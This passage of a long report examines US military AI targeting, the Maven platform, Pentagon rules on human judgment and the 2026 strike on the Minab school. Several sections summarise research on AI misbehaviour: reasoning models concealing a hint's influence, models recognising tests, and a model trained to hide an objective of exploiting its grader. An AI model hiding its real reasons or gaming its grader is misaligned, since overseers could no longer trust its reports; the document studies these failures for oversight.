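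The "reliable" principle may be the hardest for Maven to satisfy. It calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Labeling vehicles in satellite images is a well-defined use, but it is not obvious that a language model has one when it answers whatever an analyst types, inside a platform where users can build new functions themselves.

These principles bind the department's staff as internal policy. A secretary of defense issued them in a memorandum, and a later secretary can change them. They don't require anything like the senior review, in which named officials must approve a system before anyone uses it. The chain of command would handle a breach.

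Targeting doctrine sets out the steps from identifying a target to authorising an attack, so it is closer to the daily work of the people who approve strikes. Commanders are expected to follow joint doctrine unless exceptional circumstances justify a departure. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on internal documents, the Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 that allows AI a larger part in designating targets. Most of the 38-day opening campaign took place before April, so the earlier version governed most of the strikes.

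The law-of-war manual gives commanders and military lawyers the department's official reading of the law. The manual is guidance, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets are binding, and they apply to a strike whether or not software suggested it. They place duties on the people who attack, not on their equipment. Lyngaas reports that the law holds commanders responsible for decisions to use lethal force but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. The strictest rules on a strike planned with Maven therefore contain little about AI, and the principles written for AI are much looser.

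### Whether Maoz describes the rules fairly

Maoz is right that the rules rely on people understanding their systems. For weapons, the directive also requires training in how a system works and what its limitations are.

But operators can gain much of this understanding even when the system is a black box. Tests can show that a vision model fails in snow, and instructors can teach operators to distrust it there, even though nobody can explain which parameters cause the failure. So his second premise, that developers cannot interpret what happens inside advanced AI, does not show that this kind of training is futile. It is a stronger objection to the requirement for explainable technology, which, if read strictly, a large language model could hardly meet.

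His premises also leave out testing, which the directive relies on heavily. A weapon that pursues the wrong objective in trials should fail its review before any operator has to notice the problem. Testers can miss a case like the children's hospital in his thought experiment, but under the directive the operator's approval is not supposed to be the only safeguard.

The phrase "humans in the loop" fits the Pentagon's public statements better than its directive. The larger problem is that the directive's most detailed provisions on understanding do not apply to Maven. Maoz describes the general approach fairly but is imprecise about which systems it covers. Correcting him does not help the Pentagon much, because the rules require less understanding for the software that suggested targets in Iran than his premise implies.

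### What changed in 2026

The government's policy in 2026 has been to adopt military AI faster. In a January memorandum, Hegseth encouraged an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", NOTUS reports. In March, his deputy, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a program of record, a status that gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By then, every American regional command was using it.

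On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

The memorandum gives some indication of what an update might contain. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which would narrow Maoz's intention gap if engineers could achieve it. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition even if the human approved nothing in advance. The four qualities do not include explainability, although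 the memorandum orders a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum and its associated guidance. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as DiNapoli notes. That prohibition has probably lapsed in its original form, but the new memorandum called for a replacement governance policy and a classified annex, and either could restore it.

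In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the new memorandum pays "lip service" to legal and constitutional protections. The memorandum does keep commanders accountable for meeting their obligations, but it leaves the rules on human judgment to the Pentagon.

Those rules will soon apply to many more weapons. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to quickly build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems.

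### Who sets the limits: the dispute with Anthropic

While the Pentagon was loosening its approach, its supplier Anthropic was trying to keep some limits. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for a wide range of work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had ordered that its contracts permit any lawful use (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), and it demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful purposes".

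Neither restriction would have kept Claude out of Maven's work in Iran, because a person approved the strikes. The disagreement was about whether a company or the government should decide what a military AI system may do. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the chain of command answer for the use of force, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic argued that its models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons without people.

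A limit to lawful uses is also weaker than it sounds, because no American law bans autonomous weapons as such, and the Pentagon's main restraint on them is a directive that it can rewrite or waive. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in place if the directive changed, but its effect depended on the meaning of "fully autonomous". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a persistent lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive's definition covers even a supervised gun that shoots down missiles.

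Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The litigation was continuing when Lyngaas reported on it in May, and what happened afterward is unclear.

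The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's side of the argument into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The White House allows exceptions of up to a year. The policy reduces the risk that a supplier withdraws a tool in the middle of a war, but it also means that limits on the Pentagon's use of AI depend more on the Pentagon's own rules.

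### Appropriate judgment or meaningful control

The best argument for a flexible word like "appropriate" is that weapons differ in how much control is possible. The Army's C-RAM gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator has only moments to press a button, so a duty to study each target would leave the people on the base unprotected. A commander deciding whether to strike a building that has been in a database for years may have days. The same standard can require very little deliberation from the operator and much more from the commander.

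A literal requirement for a human in the loop could prohibit a useful defence against rockets, yet an officer who approved every building on a list without reading the files would satisfy it. DiNapoli objects that being "in the loop" sets no minimum standard for the quality of a person's involvement. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who understands the inputs and can change the outcome.

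He proposes *meaningful human control* as the standard for AI in targeting. It would cover target development as well as the selection and engagement of targets, so it would apply to Maven. It would also cover a system's design and testing, because a person at the end of a process cannot always make up for earlier mistakes. His example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

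DiNapoli draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro for the conditions that make a lethal decision legitimate. The person making it must have training, adequate information and enough time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the result. An officer could meet these conditions if they read the intelligence on a target that Maven suggested and had time to reject it, but not if they approved the target from a list in a few seconds. The Pentagon could truthfully report a human in the loop in either case.

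"Meaningful" is arguably no more precise than "appropriate", and British policy combines the two. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a requirement for "appropriate human oversight" alongside Ministry of Defence doctrine that calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though disjointedly, which makes his proposal sound less radical than it is.

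In practice, the changes would be to extend the standard to target development and to refuse to count approval that is merely a formality. Both would have drawbacks. If every approval in the opening campaign against Iran had required an informed person with time to deliberate, CENTCOM would have needed enough qualified reviewers for about 340 targets a day, or it would have had to strike fewer.

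## Whether operators can know why an AI system recommends a target

The Pentagon's rules call for people to understand their AI systems, but Maoz argues that they cannot. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "understand", which can mean that an officer knows how the software computed a recommended target, why it recommended that target in particular, or how often its recommendations are right.

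### Three kinds of understanding

When a computer-vision model marks a missile launcher in a satellite picture, understanding its *internal computation* means following the image through the network and working out what each stage contributes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the term "inference opacity" for models that experts cannot understand in this way. Large neural networks are opaque in this sense, so Maoz's second premise is right about them.

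The *reasons for one output* are narrower. Someone might establish that the label depended on the long tube on the truck's back and not on the tyre tracks around it. An officer can know the system's *general reliability and limits* without seeing inside it. For example, the officer might know that the model finds most launchers in open desert, misses many under netting and sometimes mistakes fuel tankers for launchers.

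An officer approving a recommendation always needs to know the system's reliability and limits to judge how much checking the recommendation requires. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, likewise states that personnel should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). The officer does not need to follow the system's internal computation. Pilots rely on autopilots without having read the code, although someone has to be able to find the fault when an autopilot fails.

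It is harder to say whether an officer must know the reasons for a particular recommendation before approving it, because "reasons" can mean either what caused the software to recommend a site or the evidence that the site is a lawful target. If a recent photograph shows launchers in the yard and an intercepted message confirms which unit owns them, the officer has good grounds for a strike even if the software picked the site because of a quirk in its training.

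But evidence of this kind settles only questions of fact. Even if every fact about a depot is correct, those facts do not explain why the software ranked it above 199 others. Maoz's premise matters most when software ranks or chooses targets, because someone on the staff then needs to know what drove the result.

### What each component can show

Maven combines image recognition, workflow software and a language model, and each gives users different information to inspect. Public accounts do not show which of this information CENTCOM's officers had on their screens.

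| Component | What a user can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The picture, the box around an object, its label and confidence score, sometimes a heatmap of the areas that mattered most | Which feature in those areas the network responded to |
| Ranking and workflow software | Source records and their dates, the ranking criteria and sometimes their weights | Errors in the records, and the weights if the software learned them from data |
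| Language model | The request, the documents supplied, the answer, links to sources and sometimes written reasoning | Which passages tipped the answer, and why it omitted others |

The user of an image classifier can at least look at the picture. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the software can label an object only if it is in the system's library. A heatmap can show that the network was responding to a truck and not to the road, but not whether it was responding to the truck's launch tube or to the tube's shadow.

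Ranking software is usually the easiest to check. If a program ranks aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, an analyst can change the weight on fuel and see whether the ranking changes. An analyst who follows a link to the source record may find that a building's military classification is based on a single old report, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether the report is still true.

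Source links are a good way to catch claims that a language model has invented, because an analyst can open the intercept and see whether it supports the summary. They are much worse for catching omissions. If a model condenses 40 reports and leaves out the only one that mentions a clinic, every claim in the summary will still match its source. The analyst would have to read all 40 reports to notice the omission, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

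### What a score of 92 per cent means

The 92 per cent in Maoz's thought experiment is the chance that a strike will succeed. An image classifier's confidence score looks similar but measures how strongly the network favours a label. The score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that about 920 of every 1,000 detections with a score of 92 per cent are right.

A system can pass this test overall and still mislead the officer using it. Suppose that testers collect 1,000 detections with a score of 92 per cent, most of them from open desert:

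| Setting | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Towns | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The testers could truthfully report perfect calibration at this score. An officer looking at a town would see a score of 92 per cent, but the chance of error there would be 26 per cent, more than three times the 8 per cent that the score implies. If the fighting then moved so that half the detections came from towns, the overall share of correct detections would fall to 84 per cent without any change in the software. The gap between displayed confidence and accuracy can be far wider in practice. The experimental Air Force system showed 90 per cent confidence and was right a quarter of the time.

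Accuracy figures for a whole system can also mislead. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* notes that the Israeli military's figure of about 90 per cent accuracy for Lavender, which gave each of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100, is unvalidated and has no stated denominator. It might mean that 90 per cent of the people Lavender flagged were militants, or that Lavender classified 90 per cent of all residents correctly. If Gaza had 30,000 militants, and Lavender missed every one of them and flagged 37,000 civilians instead, it would have made 67,000 errors and still have been 97 per cent accurate by the second measure.

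### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can give reasons in words, either in its answer or in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it generates before answering. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a standard definition under which an explanation is *faithful* if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Whether an explanation is faithful does not depend on how persuasive it sounds.

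Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint was the only change to the question, so it almost certainly caused the switch.

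The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. Models acknowledged 79 per cent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The second kind is closer to ordinary staff work, where a file often contains an earlier recommendation.

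These percentages depend heavily on the method. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. Young found 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the higher figure partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement. Both studies used exam questions, and most of the models are now old. They show that a model's stated reasons can leave out a decisive influence, but their results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for Maven.

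How much operators can learn also depends on what the screen displays. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and in none of the answers. An officer who received only a finished briefing would therefore miss many influences that they could have found in the model's chain of thought.

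In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to those of a military platform, where much of a model's information comes from other software. They gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, for example on a political question. The clues came either in the user's message or through a software tool, and either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. The researchers counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm side without the clue.

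They then measured how often an answer followed the preference (*f*) and how often the reasoning behind such an answer recorded a decision to tailor it (*v*). The share of all answers that followed the preference with no such record is:

unrecorded share = *f* × (1 − *v*)

If *f* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.6, a fifth of all answers follow the preference and leave no record of a decision to do so. Across the models, *f* was between 0.43 and 0.58. In every model, *v* was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the clue came through a tool than when it came from the user. It was also lower in every model when the model had to infer the preference. The unrecorded share was higher for tool clues in every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 percentage points.

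In the same way, a model drafting courses of action could learn from a commander's emails that he likes to strike early, and favour early strikes without mentioning the emails. Nobody has shown that this happened in Maven. It would be hard to notice, because the plan would match the commander's own preference.

Written reasoning is more useful when a model cannot solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, but also that models sometimes keep producing it long after settling on an answer. A model probably needs written reasoning to fit 40 strikes to a limited number of tanker aircraft. It does not need it to slightly favor one option over another, which is the kind of influence an intention gap would involve.

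Analysts can test a model's stated reasons. *Position* (2026) describes tests that change a factor given as decisive and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If the stated reason for ranking a depot first is its size, an analyst could halve the size in a copy of the file and run the request again. The test can catch a false reason, but somebody has to suspect an unstated reason before the test can find it.

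### Looking inside the model

Maoz recommends mechanistic interpretability, which breaks a neural network into parts people can understand in order to find what causes its outputs. Researchers can sometimes use it to check a model's explanation against its computation. In March 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match the computation they had traced.

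Another experiment from that year came closer to testing for an intention gap. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. The successful teams used several methods, so their success was not due to interpretability alone, but the result suggests that people with enough access can find an aim that ordinary users would miss.

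The main obstacles in war are access and labour. Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours to understand. Later tools have probably improved on this. US forces struck an average of 340 targets a day, and at three hours per target, tracing would have taken about 130 specialists working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon could afford that many people, but a request to rank targets may come with thousands of pages of intelligence rather than a few dozen words, and a method that succeeds a quarter of the time cannot serve as a routine check.

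The specialists would also need the model's parameters, which Anthropic keeps secret, and the military's classified prompts. Even a successful trace identifies some causes of an output without proving there were no others. For now, interpretability is more useful to engineers examining a model before the military adopts it, or after something goes wrong, than to an officer deciding on a strike.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

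Even a faithful explanation protects civilians only if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants distrusted the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

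*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers rather than software, but more detailed information removed the difference. This is evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. However, the finding concerns willingness to approve a strike, and participants could come to trust software as much as they trust people without getting better at recognising a bad target.

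Kahn and colleagues tested how information about a system's reliability affects people's decisions. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice, and let them change their answers. The advice came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, which they described as extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference.

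This is a sensible way to treat a good test record. In the experiment, however, the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so "extensively tested" was no indication of whether the advice was right, yet cadets still gave the description weight. An officer who hears that Maven has been extensively tested is in much the same position, unless he also learns what the tests covered.

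The cadets were still fairly hard to mislead. On the easier tasks, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. Their more common mistake was rejecting correct advice, which they did in 44.4 per cent of trials.

Dobos and colleagues found even less influence. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers videos of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. How often the trainees decided correctly did not differ to a statistically significant degree between videos with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could usually see whether the person held a rifle or a camera. An officer reviewing a satellite photograph of a roof has much less evidence to judge by.

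*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that explanations help. In the experiment, 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. When the aid showed how it had made its calculations and what it expected to happen, students used its advice more accurately and decided faster. Labelling the aid as "somewhat" or "highly" confident brought no overall benefit. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.

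Explanations can improve operators' overall accuracy without reducing the number of wrong recommendations they approve, which is a serious problem in targeting. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of their earlier studies, explanations mostly helped people accept correct advice and did less to help them reject wrong advice. Suppose an aid makes 200 recommendations, 150 of them right. Without explanations, operators accept 120 of the right ones and reject 30 of the 50 wrong ones, for 150 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 135 of the right ones and still reject 30 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 75 to 82.5 per cent, but operators approve 20 wrong recommendations in both cases.

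Civilian experiments have produced mixed results on whether explanations help people judge AI advice. An experiment cited in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations made people more likely to follow the advice even when their content was random. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* found that explanations did not reduce the harm done by wrong advice in a recruitment task. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made the mistake easier to see.

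The results are easier to reconcile if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it gives people something to check. A fluent paragraph about a depot's importance to enemy supply lines mostly gives an officer a reason to agree, while the date of the latest photograph or the distance to the nearest hospital can help him find out that the recommendation is wrong.

### The objection that machines have no intentions

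One reply to Maoz's essay accepts that AI systems are opaque but calls his talk of intentions a category error. It argues that a targeting model is a statistical system with parameters and error rates, that concepts from the neuroscience of human intention may not apply to it, and that the model's failures are engineering failures, which people can measure. The reply supports mechanistic interpretability because it treats a network as a mechanism and does not require anyone to believe in machine minds. But it argues that decisions to approve strikes should rest on measured behaviour. An officer who orders a Tomahawk missile strike has to know what the missile can do and how it fails, but does not have to understand the guidance algorithm.

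This is a good objection to borrowing methods from neuroscience before showing that they work on machines. It is a weaker objection to the intention gap itself, because Maoz's argument depends only on the thin, behavioural sense of "intention". An engineer who called the gap a badly specified objective would still have the same problem to solve.

Maoz also responds to the claim that measurement is enough by arguing that tests cannot cover every situation. If a scene varies in ten ways, such as weather, terrain and camouflage, and each has four possible values, there are more than a million combinations. Testers have to sample them and assume that the system behaves similarly in the rest. That assumption is usually safe for a guidance algorithm whose rules engineers wrote and can inspect, but less safe for a neural network.

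A system can also pass its tests for the wrong reasons. In 2018, American researchers found that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify which hospital system had taken the image. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the source of an image helped predict pneumonia in the original data but was misleading elsewhere. A launcher detector could similarly learn to rely on desert tracks, and tests that used only desert pictures would not reveal the problem.

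Language models add a further difficulty, because their behaviour may change when they recognise a test. Gema and colleagues found signs of this recognition in some models' reasoning. The rate reached 14 per cent of responses for Kimi K2.6 in one condition, but stayed below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of the 15 models. Excluding those responses barely changed the results. The risk is greater in a safety test, where a model that behaved better because it recognised the test would appear safer than it is.

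Testing is still necessary, because interpretability cannot yet certify a model as safe, while tests can already show that a detector fails in snow. Looking inside a model is most useful for deciding what to test next. An engineer who discovers that a detector responds to tyre tracks, for example, will know to test it on a paved road. Officers need test results for conditions like those they are facing, which an overall score does not provide.

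The reply's main example is the strike on the Minab school. It says that a model working from outdated inputs helped select the target, which would make the strike a case of measurable error rather than hidden intent. But the reply assumes that AI helped choose the school, which has not been established. If people put the building on the target list and no model recommended it, the strike doesn't support either Maoz's account of how AI fails or the reply's.

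## Outdated intelligence and the strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American intelligence database still listed the building as a military site when missiles destroyed it on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account of the error comes mostly from anonymous officials, whose explanations changed between March and September.

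### The school and the naval base

In 2013 the school building was still part of the base. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post article from 11 March, used satellite images to establish that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that the school gained its own entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a later Bloomberg investigation, reports that Bloomberg found this work was apparently complete by 2017.

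The wall was one of several changes to the site. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, a sports field now covered part of the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. A satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the Turkish site Harici's account of a CNN report.

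Analysts could also have found the school without satellite imagery. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The school was still connected to the Guard, as one of more than 30 of the same name that served families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in early July. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families, many of them Baluch. These ties did not make the school a lawful target. CENTCOM's commander claimed that the school was an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. But an American official told the Associated Press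 that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school, which suggests a mistake about what the building was, not a decision to attack a school that hid missiles.

### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools.

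Accounts of the time of the strike differ. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45. A casualty record from Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks conflicts, quotes an injured teacher who was in the yard with her pupils when the first missile hit at around 11:16. A father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the attack began. The first posts on social media appeared shortly after 11:30, so the later times are more likely.

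The number of missiles is also uncertain. Airwars counts at least two, while Iran's education ministry reported three attacks. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and the second missile hit that area. Just Security describes a third strike that probably landed close by.

Other munitions hit the base at around the same time. Human Rights Watch (2026) identified at least eight impact sites, including the school, in a satellite image from 4 March. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses them. The damage to the school fits a precision strike, and a person familiar with the attack told The Washington Post that the building was an approved target. The missile therefore probably hit where its crew had aimed it,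 which would mean the mistake happened before launch.

### How many people died

Iran's reported death toll for the strike fell as officials identified the bodies. In March, state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had been killed, figures that CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* repeated. On 9 April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced 156 dead and said 168 had been the earlier total for everyone killed. Someone had probably mistaken that total for the number of children.

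The prosecutor's count consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Of the pupils, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, although many reports call it a girls' school. Boys used the ground floor and girls used the floor above.

Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported the same two figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

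| Origin of the figure | Date | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN | March | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times | 11 March | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Minab's prosecutor, cited by Airwars | 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, cited by Associated Press | Early July | 157 to 168 | 123 named |
| UN mission, cited by EconoTimes | By October | 157 | 123 |

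The figures of 156 and 157 are the most reliable because they rest on lists of names. The older figures remained in use for months. In a letter of 13 July to Hegseth and Cooper, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited a figure of about 120 children, close to the prosecutor's, alongside the March total of at least 175.

### How the wrong entry survived

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database that American commands use to develop targets. Each possible target has its own number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab building's entry.

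The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and countries such as China and North Korea.

Descriptions of the Minab entry vary, but none of the reported labels would have led a reviewer to look for children. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the same area. Later reports describe a naval facility.

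In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site appeared to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that had no connection to the official database, so the site's entry there did not change. The Los Angeles Times reported the note in late June 2026, according to The Decoder, and an American official gave the Associated Press a similar account. According to the senators' letter, which relies on press reports, analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry. Better image analysis would help only if these analysts missed the school, and they may instead have noticed it and also recorded it in the wrong place.

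As war approached, analysts had to update thousands of entries. They started with those they considered most urgent, such as mobile targets and sites that directly threatened American forces. Fixed facilities had a lower priority, and the analysts did not get to the Minab base's entry, which was by then more than ten years old.

CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with imagery or other information from the NGA. In March, investigators could not yet explain why nobody had done so.

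The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play area had appeared. Its age would then not fully explain the mistake, because the label was even older. Whoever checked the imagery may have seen a naval building because the entry led them to expect one. More recent pictures existed. Any image from December 2025 would have been less than 90 days old on the day of the strike, recent enough to avoid the warning about old imagery in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 procedure.

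Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for software to compare old and new images during the final review before the strike. American doctrine also provides for *target vetting*, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted this target.

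A three-star commander usually gives the final approval, and a more sensitive target may go to someone more senior. The name of the person who approved this strike is not public. A building listed as military would not have seemed especially sensitive, so the wrong label may also have reduced the attention it received.

### Several checks on one record

The military uses several reviewers so that one person's mistake does not lead to a strike. Suppose that a target list contains 1,000 wrongly listed sites and that three people check each one. Each of them misses 10 per cent of errors, and their mistakes are independent. The share of errors that all three miss is:

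0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Only 0.1 per cent of the errors, or one site in the 1,000, would get through.

If all three reviewers check a site in the same database, and the database lists a school as a naval building, they will all approve the target, and they will miss every other error of this kind, however carefully they follow the procedure.

A real list would contain both kinds of error. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors are in the shared record, and the other 800 are mistakes that the reviewers can catch independently, such as mistyped coordinates.

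| Reviewers | Errors in the record that get through | Other errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who use the record | 200 | 0.8 | About 201 |
| Four who use the record | 200 | 0.08 | About 200 |
| Three who use the record and one who uses fresh sources | 20 | 0.08 | About 20 |

The fourth reviewer is almost useless if they check the same database, but stops about 180 wrongful strikes if they look at a new photograph or search for the site online.

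The wrong entry for Minab could have misled people at several stages. A lawyer who read that the target was a naval building would have had no reason to object, and the same entry would have distorted the collateral damage estimate. The analyst who checked independently in 2019 got the right answer, but the later reviewers did not see the result.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

American forces had added independent checks in recent years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) lists several, including the use of multiple intelligence sources and teams that advised commanders on the civilian environment. ProPublica describes the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm as new and ambitious. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist, was on the programme's staff.

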